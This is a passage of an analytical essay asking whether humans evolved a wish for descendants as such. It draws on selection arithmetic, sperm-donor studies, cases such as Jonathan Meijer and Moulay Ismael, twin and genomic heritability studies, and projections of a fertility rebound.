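Even a useful motive needs time to spread. As before, suppose that with an advantage of s, the ratio of copies with a gene variant to copies without it grows by a factor of about 1 + s every generation. In a population of N people there are 2N copies of each gene. A new variant starts as one copy among 2N and has almost finished spreading when only one copy of the old variant is left. The ratio has then grown from about 1/(2N) to about 2N, or by a factor of (2N)². This takes about

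t = (2/s) ln(2N)

generations. Geneticists often use 10,000 as a rough figure for the breeding population of our ancestors, which makes ln(2N) about 9.9. With 25 years to a generation, the results are:

| Advantage | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.5 per cent | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.02 per cent | 99,000 | 2.5 million |

Population size makes little difference. With ten times as many people, a 1 per cent advantage would need about 2,400 generations instead of 2,000.

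The wish for descendants could not have been useful before people could plan for them. Gabora and Kaufman say the dominant view is that modern human behaviour began about 50,000 years ago, or 2,000 generations. Other archaeologists think it developed gradually, beginning 250,000 to 300,000 years ago, or 10,000 to 12,000 generations. We can't tell from either date exactly when people began to plan decades ahead, and *Homo erectus* was hunting large animals over long distances well before both. But the two dates are reasonable limits on when people began the kind of planning that a large family would require.

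The wish would have needed an advantage of about 1 per cent to become nearly universal by now if the later date is right, or about 0.2 per cent if the earlier date is right.

This weakens the earlier objection to reading (b) that even a 0.02 per cent advantage should have been enough, because that objection allowed 50,000 generations. If people became able to plan only 12,000 generations ago, that advantage would have multiplied the ratio of people with the wish to people without it by about 11. If they became able to plan 2,000 generations ago, it would have multiplied the ratio by only 1.5. In either case, a variant that began as one copy in 20,000 would still be very rare.

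New variants also tend to disappear by chance while they are rare. The probability that one survives and spreads is roughly twice its selective advantage, so a variant with a 1 per cent advantage would have to arise about 50 times, on average, before it succeeded, and one with a 0.1 per cent advantage about 500 times.

The calculations support reading (b) less if the advantage was larger. Suppose it was 0.5 per cent, as when one person in a hundred raises three children instead of two. If the earlier date is right, the wish would have had plenty of time to spread. If the later date is right, it might have reached about half of the population by now, because a variant reaches half the population in half the time it takes to spread to everyone.

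The calculation also assumes a single new variant. The wish would have taken several times as long to evolve if it needed several new variants, each useful only after the previous one had spread. It could have evolved much faster if it needed only a change in the strength of an existing longing, because selection could have worked with differences that people already had.

Reading (b) could therefore be right even if inventive search would have given some people more descendants. It is enough that the average net gain was well under 1 per cent and that people have been able to plan for only a few thousand generations. The forager evidence makes a small average gain plausible but does not establish it, because a woman who could have shortened the gaps between her births without losing more children would have gained a good deal.

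### What would settle the matter

The most direct test of reading (b) would compare foragers who want very large families with others of similar health and status who do not. If those who wanted more children regularly raised more, and did so in ways their ordinary drives would not have led them to, that would be strong evidence against reading (b).

Such a study could detect only large gains. With the variance that Brown and colleagues report for !Kung women, researchers would need about 90 women in each group to detect a 20 per cent difference in reproductive success. To detect a 1 per cent difference, which could still have mattered a great deal to selection, they would need about 35,000 in each group. Ross and colleagues' whole collection, from 90 societies, would barely be large enough even if it included only women and recorded the wishes of each.

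Researchers could learn more by studying particular opportunities, the most promising of which is earlier weaning among the !Kung. If children weaned earlier would have survived at the same rate, women who followed their usual drives were missing a chance to have many more descendants. If the extra births would have led to as many extra deaths, weaning earlier would have brought no gain.

Reading (c) depends more on genetics and the study of how children develop. It would be hard to defend if some people had a heritable wish for many descendants that did not come from stronger sexual desire or greater pleasure in babies, because that would show that genes can produce such a wish. It would gain support if people's concern for status and family depended entirely on things they can sense, such as praise and growing up together.

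Good archaeological evidence that people half a million years ago planned many years ahead could also change the answer, because even a 0.1 per cent advantage would then have had time to spread. Defenders of reading (b) would have to argue that the wish brought almost no benefit.

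## What people who seek very many children show

Researchers are unlikely to find enough foragers who want very large families, but some men in richer societies have had dozens or hundreds of children. If any of these men wanted descendants as an end in itself and worked out new ways to have them, then humans are capable of having that goal. Having many children is poor evidence of that goal by itself, because men have also fathered large numbers for money, to help strangers, or without knowing it.

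### Ordinary sperm donors

Pacey, Pennings and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men applying to be sperm donors*, followed every man who applied to Cryos in Denmark and the United States in 2018 and 2019. Cryos could release sperm from only 444 of them, or 3.79 per cent, in line with Randall's estimate of 1 to 10 per cent. Poor semen quality ruled out 11 per cent of applicants, but 55 per cent dropped out by withdrawing, not replying, missing an appointment or never returning a questionnaire.

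Among the 5,281 men who did not drop out, 8.4 per cent succeeded. If a successful donor has 25 children, as Schou forecast, a man who persisted could expect about two children on average from applying. That is as many as most couples have, yet more than half of the men who filled in the first form gave up.

Britain has even more trouble finding sperm donors. According to *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020* (2022), by the UK's fertility regulator, the HFEA, about 400 new sperm donors a year have registered within the country since 2012. That is roughly one in 25,000 men of eligible age. A National Sperm Bank opened in 2014 with a government grant and closed less than two years later, after recruiting eight donors.

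British clinics normally ask donors to come once a week for three to six months, according to HFEA's *Donating your sperm*. The payment rose from £35 to £45 a visit in October 2024, as reported in Donor Conception Network's *Expenses, compensation and new fees for UK donors* (2024), so a donor now receives about £600 to £1,200 in all. Cryos paid €65 to €70 for each usable sample.

Researchers have asked donors why they do it. Graham, Freeman and Jadva (2019), in *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations of men donating*, surveyed 168 donors at the London Sperm Bank. They compared them with 70 men who had fathered children through Pride Angel, a website where donors and recipients meet. The 70 had taken part in a larger survey of the site, which Freeman, Jadva and colleagues (2016), in *Online sperm donation*, based on 383 men. These are the median ratings,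 from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important):

| Motive | Sperm-bank donors (168) | Website donors with children (70) | All men in the website survey (383) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Passing on genes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Having children | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Payment | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Fewer than a third of the sperm-bank donors replied to the survey, and those who did may have exaggerated their generosity. But they had little reason to invent a wish to pass on their genes, so many donors probably do have that wish. It may be weaker in other men. In *Motivational stimuli to donate sperm among non-donor students*, students rated passing on their genes lowest of the possible attractions, at an average of 2.3, and money highest, at 3.8.

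The donors do not seem to want an unlimited number of children. Only 4 of the 168 sperm-bank donors had donated anywhere else, although the rules may have deterred some. Most of the website donors had donated elsewhere, but they typically had three children through the site, and 8 of the 70 did not know how many they had. Some men on the site were also looking for sex. Forty-four per cent of the 383 preferred to donate by intercourse, though nearly all those who had fathered children had used artificial insemination.

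Legal limits do not explain this lack of ambition. A British donor can help create up to ten families, which would give him 20 children if each had two. The United States has no federal limit, according to *Dutch court orders halt on sperm donor who produced 550+ children* (Basile, 2023). The recommended maximum there is 25 births per donor in a population of 800,000, which would allow more than 10,000 births if a donor's sperm were spread evenly across the country.

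Some donors have many more children than they agreed to. From 1992, Dutch clinics had a guideline of at most 25 children per donor, and since April 2025 the law has limited each donor to 12 families. *Regulering in Nederland van massadonatie in internationale context* (Dijksterhuis, ten Oever and colleagues, 2025) reports that when officials combined the clinics' records, they found 85 donors with more than 25 children. Some of these men had donated at several clinics, but clinics had also often used sperm more times, or for longer, than the donor had consented to.

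### The Dutch donor with hundreds of children

Jonathan Meijer knew he was exceeding the limits. In April 2023, a court in The Hague ordered him to stop donating sperm to new parents or face fines of up to €100,000 (DutchNews.nl, 2023). The judge found that he had deliberately misinformed parents about how many children he had, DW reported.

The fullest account of his methods is *Dagvaarding in kort geding* (2023), the summons with which Stichting Donorkind, a foundation for donor-conceived people, and one of the mothers began the case. It is the claimants' version, but much of it relies on his own statements. He had at least 102 children through 11 Dutch clinics, and he told a newspaper that when he finished at one clinic he went on to the next. If a clinic asked whether he donated elsewhere, he said no.

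Dutch clinics stopped offering his sperm to new families in 2017, but he kept donating abroad and privately. He registered with Cryos under a false name. He also advertised on at least eight websites and in Facebook groups in several languages, using different accounts and photographs of his children.

Meijer's own count of his children rose from 250 in February 2021 to 550 by the time of the case. The foundation thinks the true number may be much higher. It estimates that he had 450 through Cryos alone, based on 200 donations, 15 straws of sperm per donation and a 15 per cent success rate per straw. That estimate assumes customers used every straw, and Meijer put the Cryos figure at 40 to 50. Dutch mothers had traced 287 of his children. On average, even that many children would carry more than 140 copies of a rare gene he had, compared with 1 among the children of a father of two.

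Meijer's defence was that he acted in the interest of prospective parents, not his own, according to Above the Law (2023). He had earlier told *de Volkskrant* that he liked the idea of parents and children keeping in touch like one big family. He agreed that an urge to reproduce played a part, and said he thought all donors liked the idea of having more offspring.

Sex was probably not his main aim, because the women usually inseminated themselves. Private donations also brought him little money. Recipients paid his travel costs and for an infection test. He may well have wanted to help people, but that does not explain why he deceived them. A desire for status is more plausible, since the summons cites a report that mass donors compete to father the most children.

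His visits to Cryos are harder to explain by status. By his own account, he went to Copenhagen for four days a month. Cryos never told donors about pregnancies, so neither he nor anyone else could count the children, and nobody could admire him for them. Cryos paid him, so the visits don't prove that he wanted descendants he would never meet, but he comes closer to having a fitness goal than most of the other men here.

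Whatever his motive, he searched inventively for ways to have more children, using travel, lies and social media accounts. He also had time to make music and post videos about investing. This is strong evidence against the claim that pursuing descendants takes more computation than a human brain can manage. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same pursuit would have been worth a forager's time.

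### Fertility doctors and a withdrawn essay

Several fertility doctors have secretly used their own sperm to treat patients. *Schadevergoeding preconceptionele fout* (2023), a Dutch legal article, cites reports about Jan Karbaat's dozens of children and the children of a gynaecologist in Zwolle.

These doctors had an unusually good opportunity to have descendants, and because they kept it secret, they cannot have done it for public admiration. But a doctor with no donor available that day might have used his own sperm just because it was free and his patient wanted to become pregnant. Others may have enjoyed the deception or found it sexually exciting. It would help to know how often they used their own sperm when they had another suitable donor's, because a doctor who wanted descendants would have done so regularly and one who was only short of donors would not.

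Shoshannah Tekofsky mentioned one of these doctors when she defended her essay *Deprecated*, which originally claimed that some people are fitness maximisers. A commenter replied that none of the doctors he had read about had done nearly as much as a fitness maximiser would. He said that none had asked or bribed colleagues to use his sperm, and none seemed to have spent any money on having more offspring. With a few million dollars in savings, they could have arranged a dozen surrogate pregnancies just by paying for them.

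This was one of the comments that changed Tekofsky's mind. She had assumed surrogacy was mostly illegal, and when she learned it was legal in parts of the United States, she no longer understood what had motivated the doctors. Another commenter proposed that a real optimiser searches creatively, and without a fixed end, for ways to greatly increase something. By that standard, choosing a healthy partner and giving up a career to raise a family is not enough. Tekofsky had been using the word more loosely, and she withdrew the claim.

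Her essay also argued that most people would accept some changes that raise fitness, such as a pill that made healthy food delicious and unhealthy food disgusting. One reader said he would take the pill to lose weight and live longer, and that having more children had not crossed his mind. So even if everyone took the pill, we would not learn whether anyone wanted descendants.

Tekofsky's description of her feelings is more interesting evidence. During her first pregnancy, she began to feel like part of an organism that extends over generations, and her own needs began to seem less important than those of her bloodline. The commenter who had proposed the stricter definition answered that someone with a fitness goal would already have felt this way about her cousins, though less strongly. By Hamilton's rule, a cousin's child should matter a quarter as much as one's own grandchild (1/16 against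 1/4). A change that begins with pregnancy looks more like a mother's love for her child than a fitness goal.

That is probably right about where the feeling came from. But love for one child can grow into a concern for descendants in general, and Tekofsky seems to have such a concern. Even so, she said she would not do everything possible to increase the number of copies of her genes.

### Rich men who have sought many children

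Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, used his wealth to go further than the doctors did. He wrote on Telegram in July 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children in 12 countries. He said he first donated sperm to help a friend and continued because the head of the clinic told him that good donors were scarce and that donating was his civic duty. A Moscow clinic later advertised free IVF, at Durov's expense, to women who chose his sperm. TekhneMakre had said that men who cared about spreading their genes would pay sperm banks, and Durov's funding comes close to that.

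In 2018, a Bangkok court gave Mitsutoki Shigeta, the son of a Japanese billionaire, custody of 13 children whom Thai surrogates had borne for him. The founder of a clinic he had used told reporters that Shigeta wanted 10 to 15 babies a year for as long as he lived, and that he had talked about winning elections with his family's votes. This account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, he had no final number of children in mind.

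Durov says he wanted to help others, and Shigeta's motives may have been partly political. Other rich men with large families, such as Elon Musk, say that falling birth rates threaten civilisation. We can partly separate these aims from a wish for descendants by asking whether other people's children would do just as well. A man who cared only about the birth rate could pay for strangers to have children with any donor they liked. If he will pay only when the children are his, he must want something else as well, though it could be pride in his own qualities or a famous name rather than a wish for descendants.

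Unlike members of high-fertility religious groups, none of these men seems to have been following a rule shared by everyone around him. They are also so few that each may have arrived at his plan through an unusual combination of ordinary motives.

### Moulay Ismael of Morocco

Before sperm banks, a ruler could have hundreds of children by controlling hundreds of women. The usual example is Moulay Ismael, who became emperor of Morocco in 1672. The Guinness Book of Records credits him with 888 children. The French diplomat Dominique Busnot visited in 1704 and reported that the emperor had 600 sons by 4 wives and 500 concubines. Midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters at birth.

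Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014), in *The Case of Moulay Ismael*, tested whether this was physically possible. They added the expected number of daughters to the 600 sons, which gave a target of 1,171 children in 32 years. They simulated a harem of 504 women, using three published models of how likely a woman is to conceive on each day of her cycle. They allowed for miscarriages, deaths in early childhood, a taboo on sex during menstruation, and a tendency to find women more attractive when they are fertile.

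| Model of conception | Sex acts a day needed for 1,171 children | Children from one act a day | Women beyond whom extra ones add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcox-Weinberg | 1.43 | 802 | about 70 |
| Barrett-Marshall | 1.63 | 713 | about 65 |
| Jöchle | 0.83 | 1,387 | about 110 |

The reported number was therefore possible, though it would have required a strenuous routine. When Oberzaucher and Grammer also let sperm quality decline with age, the totals in the third column fell by almost a quarter. The Jöchle model gives the highest figures because it is based partly on data from soldiers' wives who rarely saw their husbands, and it assumes that infrequent sex may itself trigger ovulation. That assumption is speculative, but Busnot's figure is also feasible under the other two models. The evidence for the figure comes mostly from one visitor's report.

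Moulay Ismael's behaviour fits a desire for power and sex better than a desire for descendants. A man who wanted descendants would not have had hundreds of his daughters killed, since a daughter carries as many of her father's genes as a son does, apart from those on the sex chromosomes. He also kept about 400 more women than he needed to maximize his number of children. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest he may have wanted to keep them from other men. In principle that could have raised his relative fitness, but 400 women were too few to make much difference in a whole country.

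The Iranian king Fath-Ali Shah was another such ruler. According to *The offspring sex ratio at birth in one of the largest human harems*, two historians credit him with 260 children, 159 of whom died before he did. The 101 who outlived him are still far more children than any ordinary man has.

Most men who compete for a throne do not get it, so a wish for descendants need not have spread quickly even if it helped a few men to become emperors. Suppose the struggle leaves each competitor with two fewer children on average, and the winner has 1,170 more. The ambition then raises the average number of children only if fewer than 585 men compete. Our ancestors were also foragers for nearly all of the time in which the wish could have evolved, and no forager could guard 500 women. Meijer's methods would not have helped them either, since he depended on clinics, freezers and strangers who were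 willing to raise his children without him.

### Whether their children inherit the wish

If the wish for very many children is partly genetic, some of these men will have passed it on. Studying the men alone can't show whether it is, because they could have picked up the ambition from a book, a friend or a rival. But children conceived with donated sperm inherit the donor's genes and grow up in other homes, so researchers could check whether they share his wish.

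Researchers could compare Meijer's children with ordinary donors' children who grew up in similar families. If his wish for very many children depended on a single rare gene, about half of his children would carry it, and an unusual number of them should eventually want very large families. If it depended on many genes, the difference between the groups would be much smaller. His oldest children are only now reaching adulthood. Many of his children also know who he is, so they may imitate him or deliberately do the opposite.

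The fertility doctors' children are a better group to study first. Many of them are already middle-aged, and those who grew up without knowing who their father was could not have copied him. Even if they had more children than other donor-conceived people, researchers would still have to find out whether these people had inherited a wish for descendants or something else, such as a stronger sex drive, a greater fondness for babies, or their father's willingness to break rules.

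## Whether selection now favours a direct wish for children

Contraception may already be changing what selection favours, even among people who have never thought of donating sperm. Couples with reliable contraception can have roughly as many children as they choose, so people with a stronger heritable wish for children should now leave more descendants. If other drives were once enough to produce children but no longer are, inherited differences in that wish should matter more than they used to.

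In the comments on Soares's essay, Tekofsky predicted that in a few generations everyone alive would be descended from people who wanted children whatever their sex drive. Another commenter, tailcalled, expected people eventually to pursue fitness itself. These predictions involve different traits, and selection could favour at least three. The first is liking babies so much that one wants another when the youngest starts school. The second is wanting a large family of a set size, perhaps six children, and stopping there. The third is wanting more descendants without a set number, and looking for other ways to have them, such as sperm banks.

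### Heritability and the breeder's equation

Heritability, written h², is the share of the variance in a trait within one population that comes from genetic differences between its members. An h² of 0.3 for number of children means that genetic differences account for 30 per cent of the variance in how many children people in that population have, not 30 per cent of any one person's children. Heritability can change when people's circumstances change.

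Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, so the simplest estimate is

h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. If these were 0.35 and 0.20, h² would be 0.30. The method assumes that identical twins do not have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins. If identical twins spend more time together and copy each other's decisions about having children, the estimate is too high.

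Animal breeders use heritability to predict how much a trait will change in one generation:

R = h² × S

R is the response, or the change in the average, and S is the selection differential, or the difference between the parents' average and the whole population's. For family size, S is the average number of children among parents, counting each parent once for every child, minus the average among all adults.

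Suppose that out of 100 women, 20 have no children, 20 have one, 35 have two, 15 have three and 10 have four. They have 175 children, an average of 1.75 each. But the average child has a mother with 2.6 children, because large families contain more children. S is therefore 2.6 − 1.75 = 0.85. With a heritability of 0.3, R is 0.3 × 0.85 ≈ 0.26, so the next generation should average about 2.0.

S always equals the variance in family size divided by the average. If children arrived at random, the variance would equal the average and S would be 1. With a heritability of 0.3, average family size would then grow by 0.3 children per woman every generation, which is very fast for natural selection.

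The equation assumes that parents and children resemble each other because of their genes, that those genes keep having the same effects, and that nothing else changes. If genetic change adds 0.3 children while more expensive housing and later marriage take away 0.5, the average falls by 0.2 even though selection favours larger families. Something similar has happened to the age at which women become mothers. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* notes that selection strongly favours early births, yet women in Europe and the United States had their first child later and later in the second half of the twentieth century.

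The genes that selection favours can also change. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* cites about 15,000 English wills showing that the richest men once left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. After the Industrial Revolution, higher income became associated with having fewer children in much of the world. A gene that helped people earn money could therefore have increased how many children they had before the Industrial Revolution and reduced it afterwards.

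### Whether genes came to matter more

*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) explains why heritability should have risen. Over a long period in stable conditions, selection removes most of the genetic differences that affect fertility. When conditions change, differences that used to have little effect begin to matter. Before contraception, a woman who wanted two children and one who wanted six might have had equally large families, but now each can have the number she wants.

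The best test comes from Danish twins. As Collins and Page report, Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen found that the heritability of women's number of children was close to zero before the fall in births and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. Collins and Page also cite an American study that covered what people wanted, and *The Biodemography of Fertility* collects further estimates:

| Group | Trait | Heritability |
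|---|---|---|
| Danish women born 1880–1890 | Number of children | 0.43 |
| Swedish women born 1915–1929 | Number of children | 0.24 |
| Danish men born 1953–1959 | Number of children | 0.28 |
| British women born 1930–1939 | Age at first birth | 0.35 |
| Danish women born 1931–1952 | Age at first birth | 0.002 |
| Recent Americans | Number of children | 0.33 (median) |
| Recent Americans | Desired, ideal and expected number | 0.24 to 0.76 |

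The mismatch account predicts the rise in Denmark, but the rise could also have occurred if inherited differences affected how long women stayed at school or how carefully they used contraception. The last row is the most direct evidence about the wish for children. It suggests the wish is partly heritable, but the range is too wide to tell us much about how strong the genetic influence is. Some estimates for number of children are also lower. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a figure of about 0.15, from a study of birth intervals that controlled carefully for outside influences, which would halve the predicted response.

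The earliest comparisons of parents' and children's family sizes in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* come from the British upper classes in the nineteenth century. The correlation between mothers' and daughters' numbers of children was 0.21 among 1,000 pairs from titled families in which both women's marriages had lasted at least 15 years, but only 0.04 in a broader sample of 4,418 pairs.

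In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher reported that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. A daughter gets half her genes from her mother, so doubling 0.21 gives a heritability of about 0.4. The grandmother's figure is almost exactly half the mother's, as genetic inheritance predicts. If daughters simply copied their mothers, it would be about 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.04. But a family's religion or social class can also last for three generations, and would produce much the same pattern.

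If the wish for children had become steadily more important, we might expect the resemblance between parents' and children's family sizes to have grown. Most studies of rich countries found that it grew or held steady for people born around the middle of the twentieth century. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s.

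The evidence from poorer countries is also mixed. *Intergenerational fertility correlations in contemporary developing counties* found that the link between parents' and children's fertility was usually small, and stronger among rural women and those without schooling, who would be expected to have less control over their births. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition*, which used data from 40 developing countries, supports a more complicated pattern in which the resemblance between mothers' and daughters' fertility is weaker early in the fall in births and stronger later. The Danish rise is good evidence for the prediction, but a similar rise does not seem to have happened everywhere.

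### What the genomic studies measured

Twin studies cannot identify the genes involved. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015) estimated how much common genetic variants influence women's number of children and age at first birth, which avoided some of the problems of twin studies. Later researchers have looked for the individual variants.

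In the largest such study, *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023), Mathieson, Day and colleagues compared the DNA of 785,604 people of European ancestry with how many children each had. They found 43 places in the genome linked to number of children or childlessness. When they checked 41 of these in 34,367 Finnish women, 35 had an effect in the same direction.

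Each copy of a favourable variant added between 0.012 and 0.025 children. At 0.02, 25 people with two copies each would have 46 children between them, compared with 45 for 25 people with none. That is a selective advantage of about 1 per cent per copy, so selection is acting on these variants now. But even if all 34 variants with a clear link to number of children had the largest effect, they would explain less than 1 per cent of the variance in how many children people have.

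Current evidence does not suggest that most of these variants work by making people want children. Many are in or near genes that affect puberty, sex hormones, sperm or the menopause. One variant affects how the body makes certain fatty acids. Its frequency in Europe has risen from under 10 per cent 10,000 years ago to between 60 and 75 per cent today, and people who have it still have slightly more children. None of the 53 other regions of the genome that showed signs of past selection had a detectable link with number of children now.

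The variants with the strongest link are in the gene CADM2, and Mathieson and colleagues think these variants probably work by making people more willing to take risks. This suggests an alternative to Tekofsky's prediction. Where contraception is available, people can have many children because they want them or because they are careless about preventing them, and selection will favour either tendency if it is heritable.

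*Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* (Fieder and Huber, 2026) points to a similar conclusion. The study used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, for 2,713 men and 2,980 women in Wisconsin. People with a genetic tendency to prefer smaller rewards now over larger ones later also tended to have variants associated with less education and an earlier first birth. If early births lead to more descendants, selection may be favouring people who plan less, but searching inventively for ways to have more descendants would take a great deal of planning.

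Childlessness is just as hard to interpret, because a woman who never wanted children and a woman who never found a partner both count as having none. *Life without sex* reports that never having had sex is partly heritable, and that the genes involved overlap with those for having fewer children. *Using Polygenic Scores in Social Science Research* found that women's genetic scores for fertility also reflect education and late marriage. Infertility seems to matter less, since *Genome-wide analyses identify 25 infertility loci and relationships with reproductive traits* found that common variants accounted for under 10 per cent of differences in the risk of each type of infertility. Selection will act more on genes that affect the wish for children if more people are childless by choice in future, and more on whatever helps people find a partner if more people fail to find one.

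Selection for more children therefore need not change the wish for children very much. The expected rise in desired family size per generation is

ΔW = r × h_W × h_N × σ_W × σ_N / f

where W is the number of children people want, N is the number they have, f is the average of N, and r is how closely the genetic influences on the two are correlated. The h terms are the square roots of the heritabilities, and the σ terms are standard deviations. Suppose that people have 2 children on average with a variance of 2, that the standard deviation of desired family size is 1, and that the heritabilities are 0.36 for W and 0.25 for N. If r is 0.5, desired family size rises by about 0.1 a generation, while the number of children rises by 0.25. If r is zero, people have more children without wanting any more than before.

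### Projections of a rebound

The United Nations' projections assume that births per woman in low-fertility countries will settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation. They set heritability at 0.3, assumed that family sizes vary as they would if children arrived at random, and spread each generation's response over six five-year steps. Births per woman therefore rise by 0.3/6 = 0.05 in each step. A country starting at 1.5 births per woman would take 12 steps, or 60 years, to reach 2.1, about the number needed to keep a population stable.

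| Births per woman, 2095–2100 | UN method | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

World population would reach 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion. Collins and Page say that new technology or new ways of life could delay the rise, and that their model includes neither.

The predicted rise has not happened so far. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a recent increase in births in developed countries was the start of a broad recovery. *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reported that births in high-income countries had fallen to record lows by March 2026. Fourteen years is only half a generation, so this does not refute the genetic argument, but it does show how easily other influences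 can hide the predicted response.

The longer record is harder to reconcile with the model. Births in most of Europe began to fall about five generations ago. At 0.3 children a generation, selection should have added 1.5 children per woman since then, which is about as many as women in many European countries now have. Either other factors lowered births by 1.5 per woman more than the recorded fall, or selection has been much weaker than in the model. The second seems more likely to me to be at least part of the answer, because much of the resemblance between parents and children may come from upbringing.

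People from large families have more than their share of children. Collins and Page cite a Danish study of people born in 1968 and 1969, in which the 8.8 per cent with four or more siblings had 15.1 per cent of the cohort's children by the end of 1994. But the cohort was then no older than 26, so the figure may partly reflect people from large families having children earlier.

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) treats the fall in births as a cultural process. As *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes the models, people inherit a preference for a small or large family from their parents but can pick up a way of life from anyone. At the start, 80 per cent would prefer a small family. When a way of life with few children appears, it spreads quickly among them and births fall. If children inherit their parents' preferences faithfully,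 people who want large families then become more common each generation, and births recover. Births stay low only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing.

That condition is plausible, since longer education, new careers and better contraception all arrived within a few generations. Collins and Page answer that only a different kind of change would put off people who kept having children through all of these. They may be right, but nobody knows how many such changes are still to come.

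Robin Hanson, in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, is suspicious of the claim that selection will now reverse falling births, because it did not reverse the decline of ancient empires or the fall in births over the last few centuries. The ancient cases are weak evidence, because heritability may have been close to zero before people could control births well. The recent centuries are a better objection. Someone who co-wrote the 2019 journal version of Collins and Page's paper replied that it is a fair question whether births will recover to replacement level, and that heritability is one of several forces.

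### Growth and retention in religious groups

Groups that have many children grow only if enough of those children stay and have large families too. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, express this with a simple model that counts only women. If women in the group have F daughters on average, and a share p of the daughters keep their mothers' way of life, the group shrinks when

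p × F < 1

assuming nobody joins from outside. With 1.2 daughters each and 80 per cent retention, p × F is 0.96. Letting outsiders join does not always help. If other women have 0.33 daughters each and a quarter of those daughters join the group, the whole population still shrinks by about 1.3 per cent a generation in the long run.

The Hutterites, whose families once averaged more than ten children, are far above this threshold. If nine children per couple reach adulthood and 85 per cent of them stay and marry within the group, each couple is replaced by 9 × 0.85 = 7.65 adults, so the group grows 3.8-fold in a generation and about 56-fold in three. It would keep growing as long as more than 22 per cent stayed. If only four children per couple reached adulthood, more than half would have to stay for the group to grow, and if only two and a half did, more than 80 per cent would.

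Such groups can therefore become a large part of a population, but only while they keep both their birth rate and their members. Many larger religious populations have not done this. Arenberg and colleagues report that, among both religious and non-religious Americans, women born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer children than women born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who called themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019. Births fell in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 Indian subgroups that Arenberg and colleagues examined.

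The growth of a group like the Hutterites is also poor evidence of a heritable wish for children. Members grow up among large families and share a religion that encourages having many children, so a child adopted into the group might well have as many children as one born there. Selection could still occur if the people who left mostly wanted fewer children, because any genes behind that preference would leave with them. To test this, researchers could compare the family sizes of people who left with those of their siblings who stayed. They could then check whether the leavers' children, who grew up outside the group, wanted more children than their neighbours did.

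### From wanting children to inventing ways to have them

The evidence on number of children does not distinguish between liking babies, wanting a large family and pursuing descendants inventively. The American figures on desired family size concern wanting a large family, though they may partly reflect liking babies, since someone who loves babies will probably say they want more children. Neither those figures nor the genomic studies measured whether people pursue descendants inventively.

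A Hutterite mother of ten has far more descendants than most people, but she has them in the ordinary way. Thomas Kwa, another of Soares's commenters, similarly pointed out that women who want to raise successful children do not donate eggs, look for ways around donation limits or persuade male relatives to donate sperm. Rob Bensinger suggested that if having many poor children with few options led to more descendants, a person who cared only about fitness would be strongly tempted to do it, while most loving parents would be appalled.

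Selection would favour the third trait strongly if some people inherited it. By the previous section's figures, a man who persisted with an application to a sperm bank could expect about two extra children. Suppose a rare gene made every male carrier apply and had no effect on women. Male carriers would have four children instead of two and female carriers would still have two, so the gene would become 1.5 times as common each generation and about 58 times as common after ten. Its advantage would be 50 per cent, compared with around 1 per cent for the variants that Mathieson and colleagues found.

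That advantage could not last, because sperm banks have a limited number of customers and would turn away more applicants as the gene spread. There is also no evidence that such a gene exists. A stronger liking for babies requires only a change in a feeling people already have. If selection strengthened that liking enough, most couples might have as many children as they could manage, and inventive search would again add little to what people's drives already led them to do.

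Larger families would therefore not show that a fitness goal was emerging. Better evidence would be a growing number of people who donated sperm or eggs without pay, paid for the chance to donate, or sought descendants they would never meet. Researchers would have to allow for changes in fees, rules and public attitudes, any of which could produce the same trend. They would also need to show that the behaviour was heritable, for instance by finding that identical twins were more alike in it than fraternal twins, even after accounting for fondness for babies and the number of children people wanted at home. Finally, they would need to show that people with this inherited tendency had more surviving children than others, and that the tendency was becoming more common over generations.
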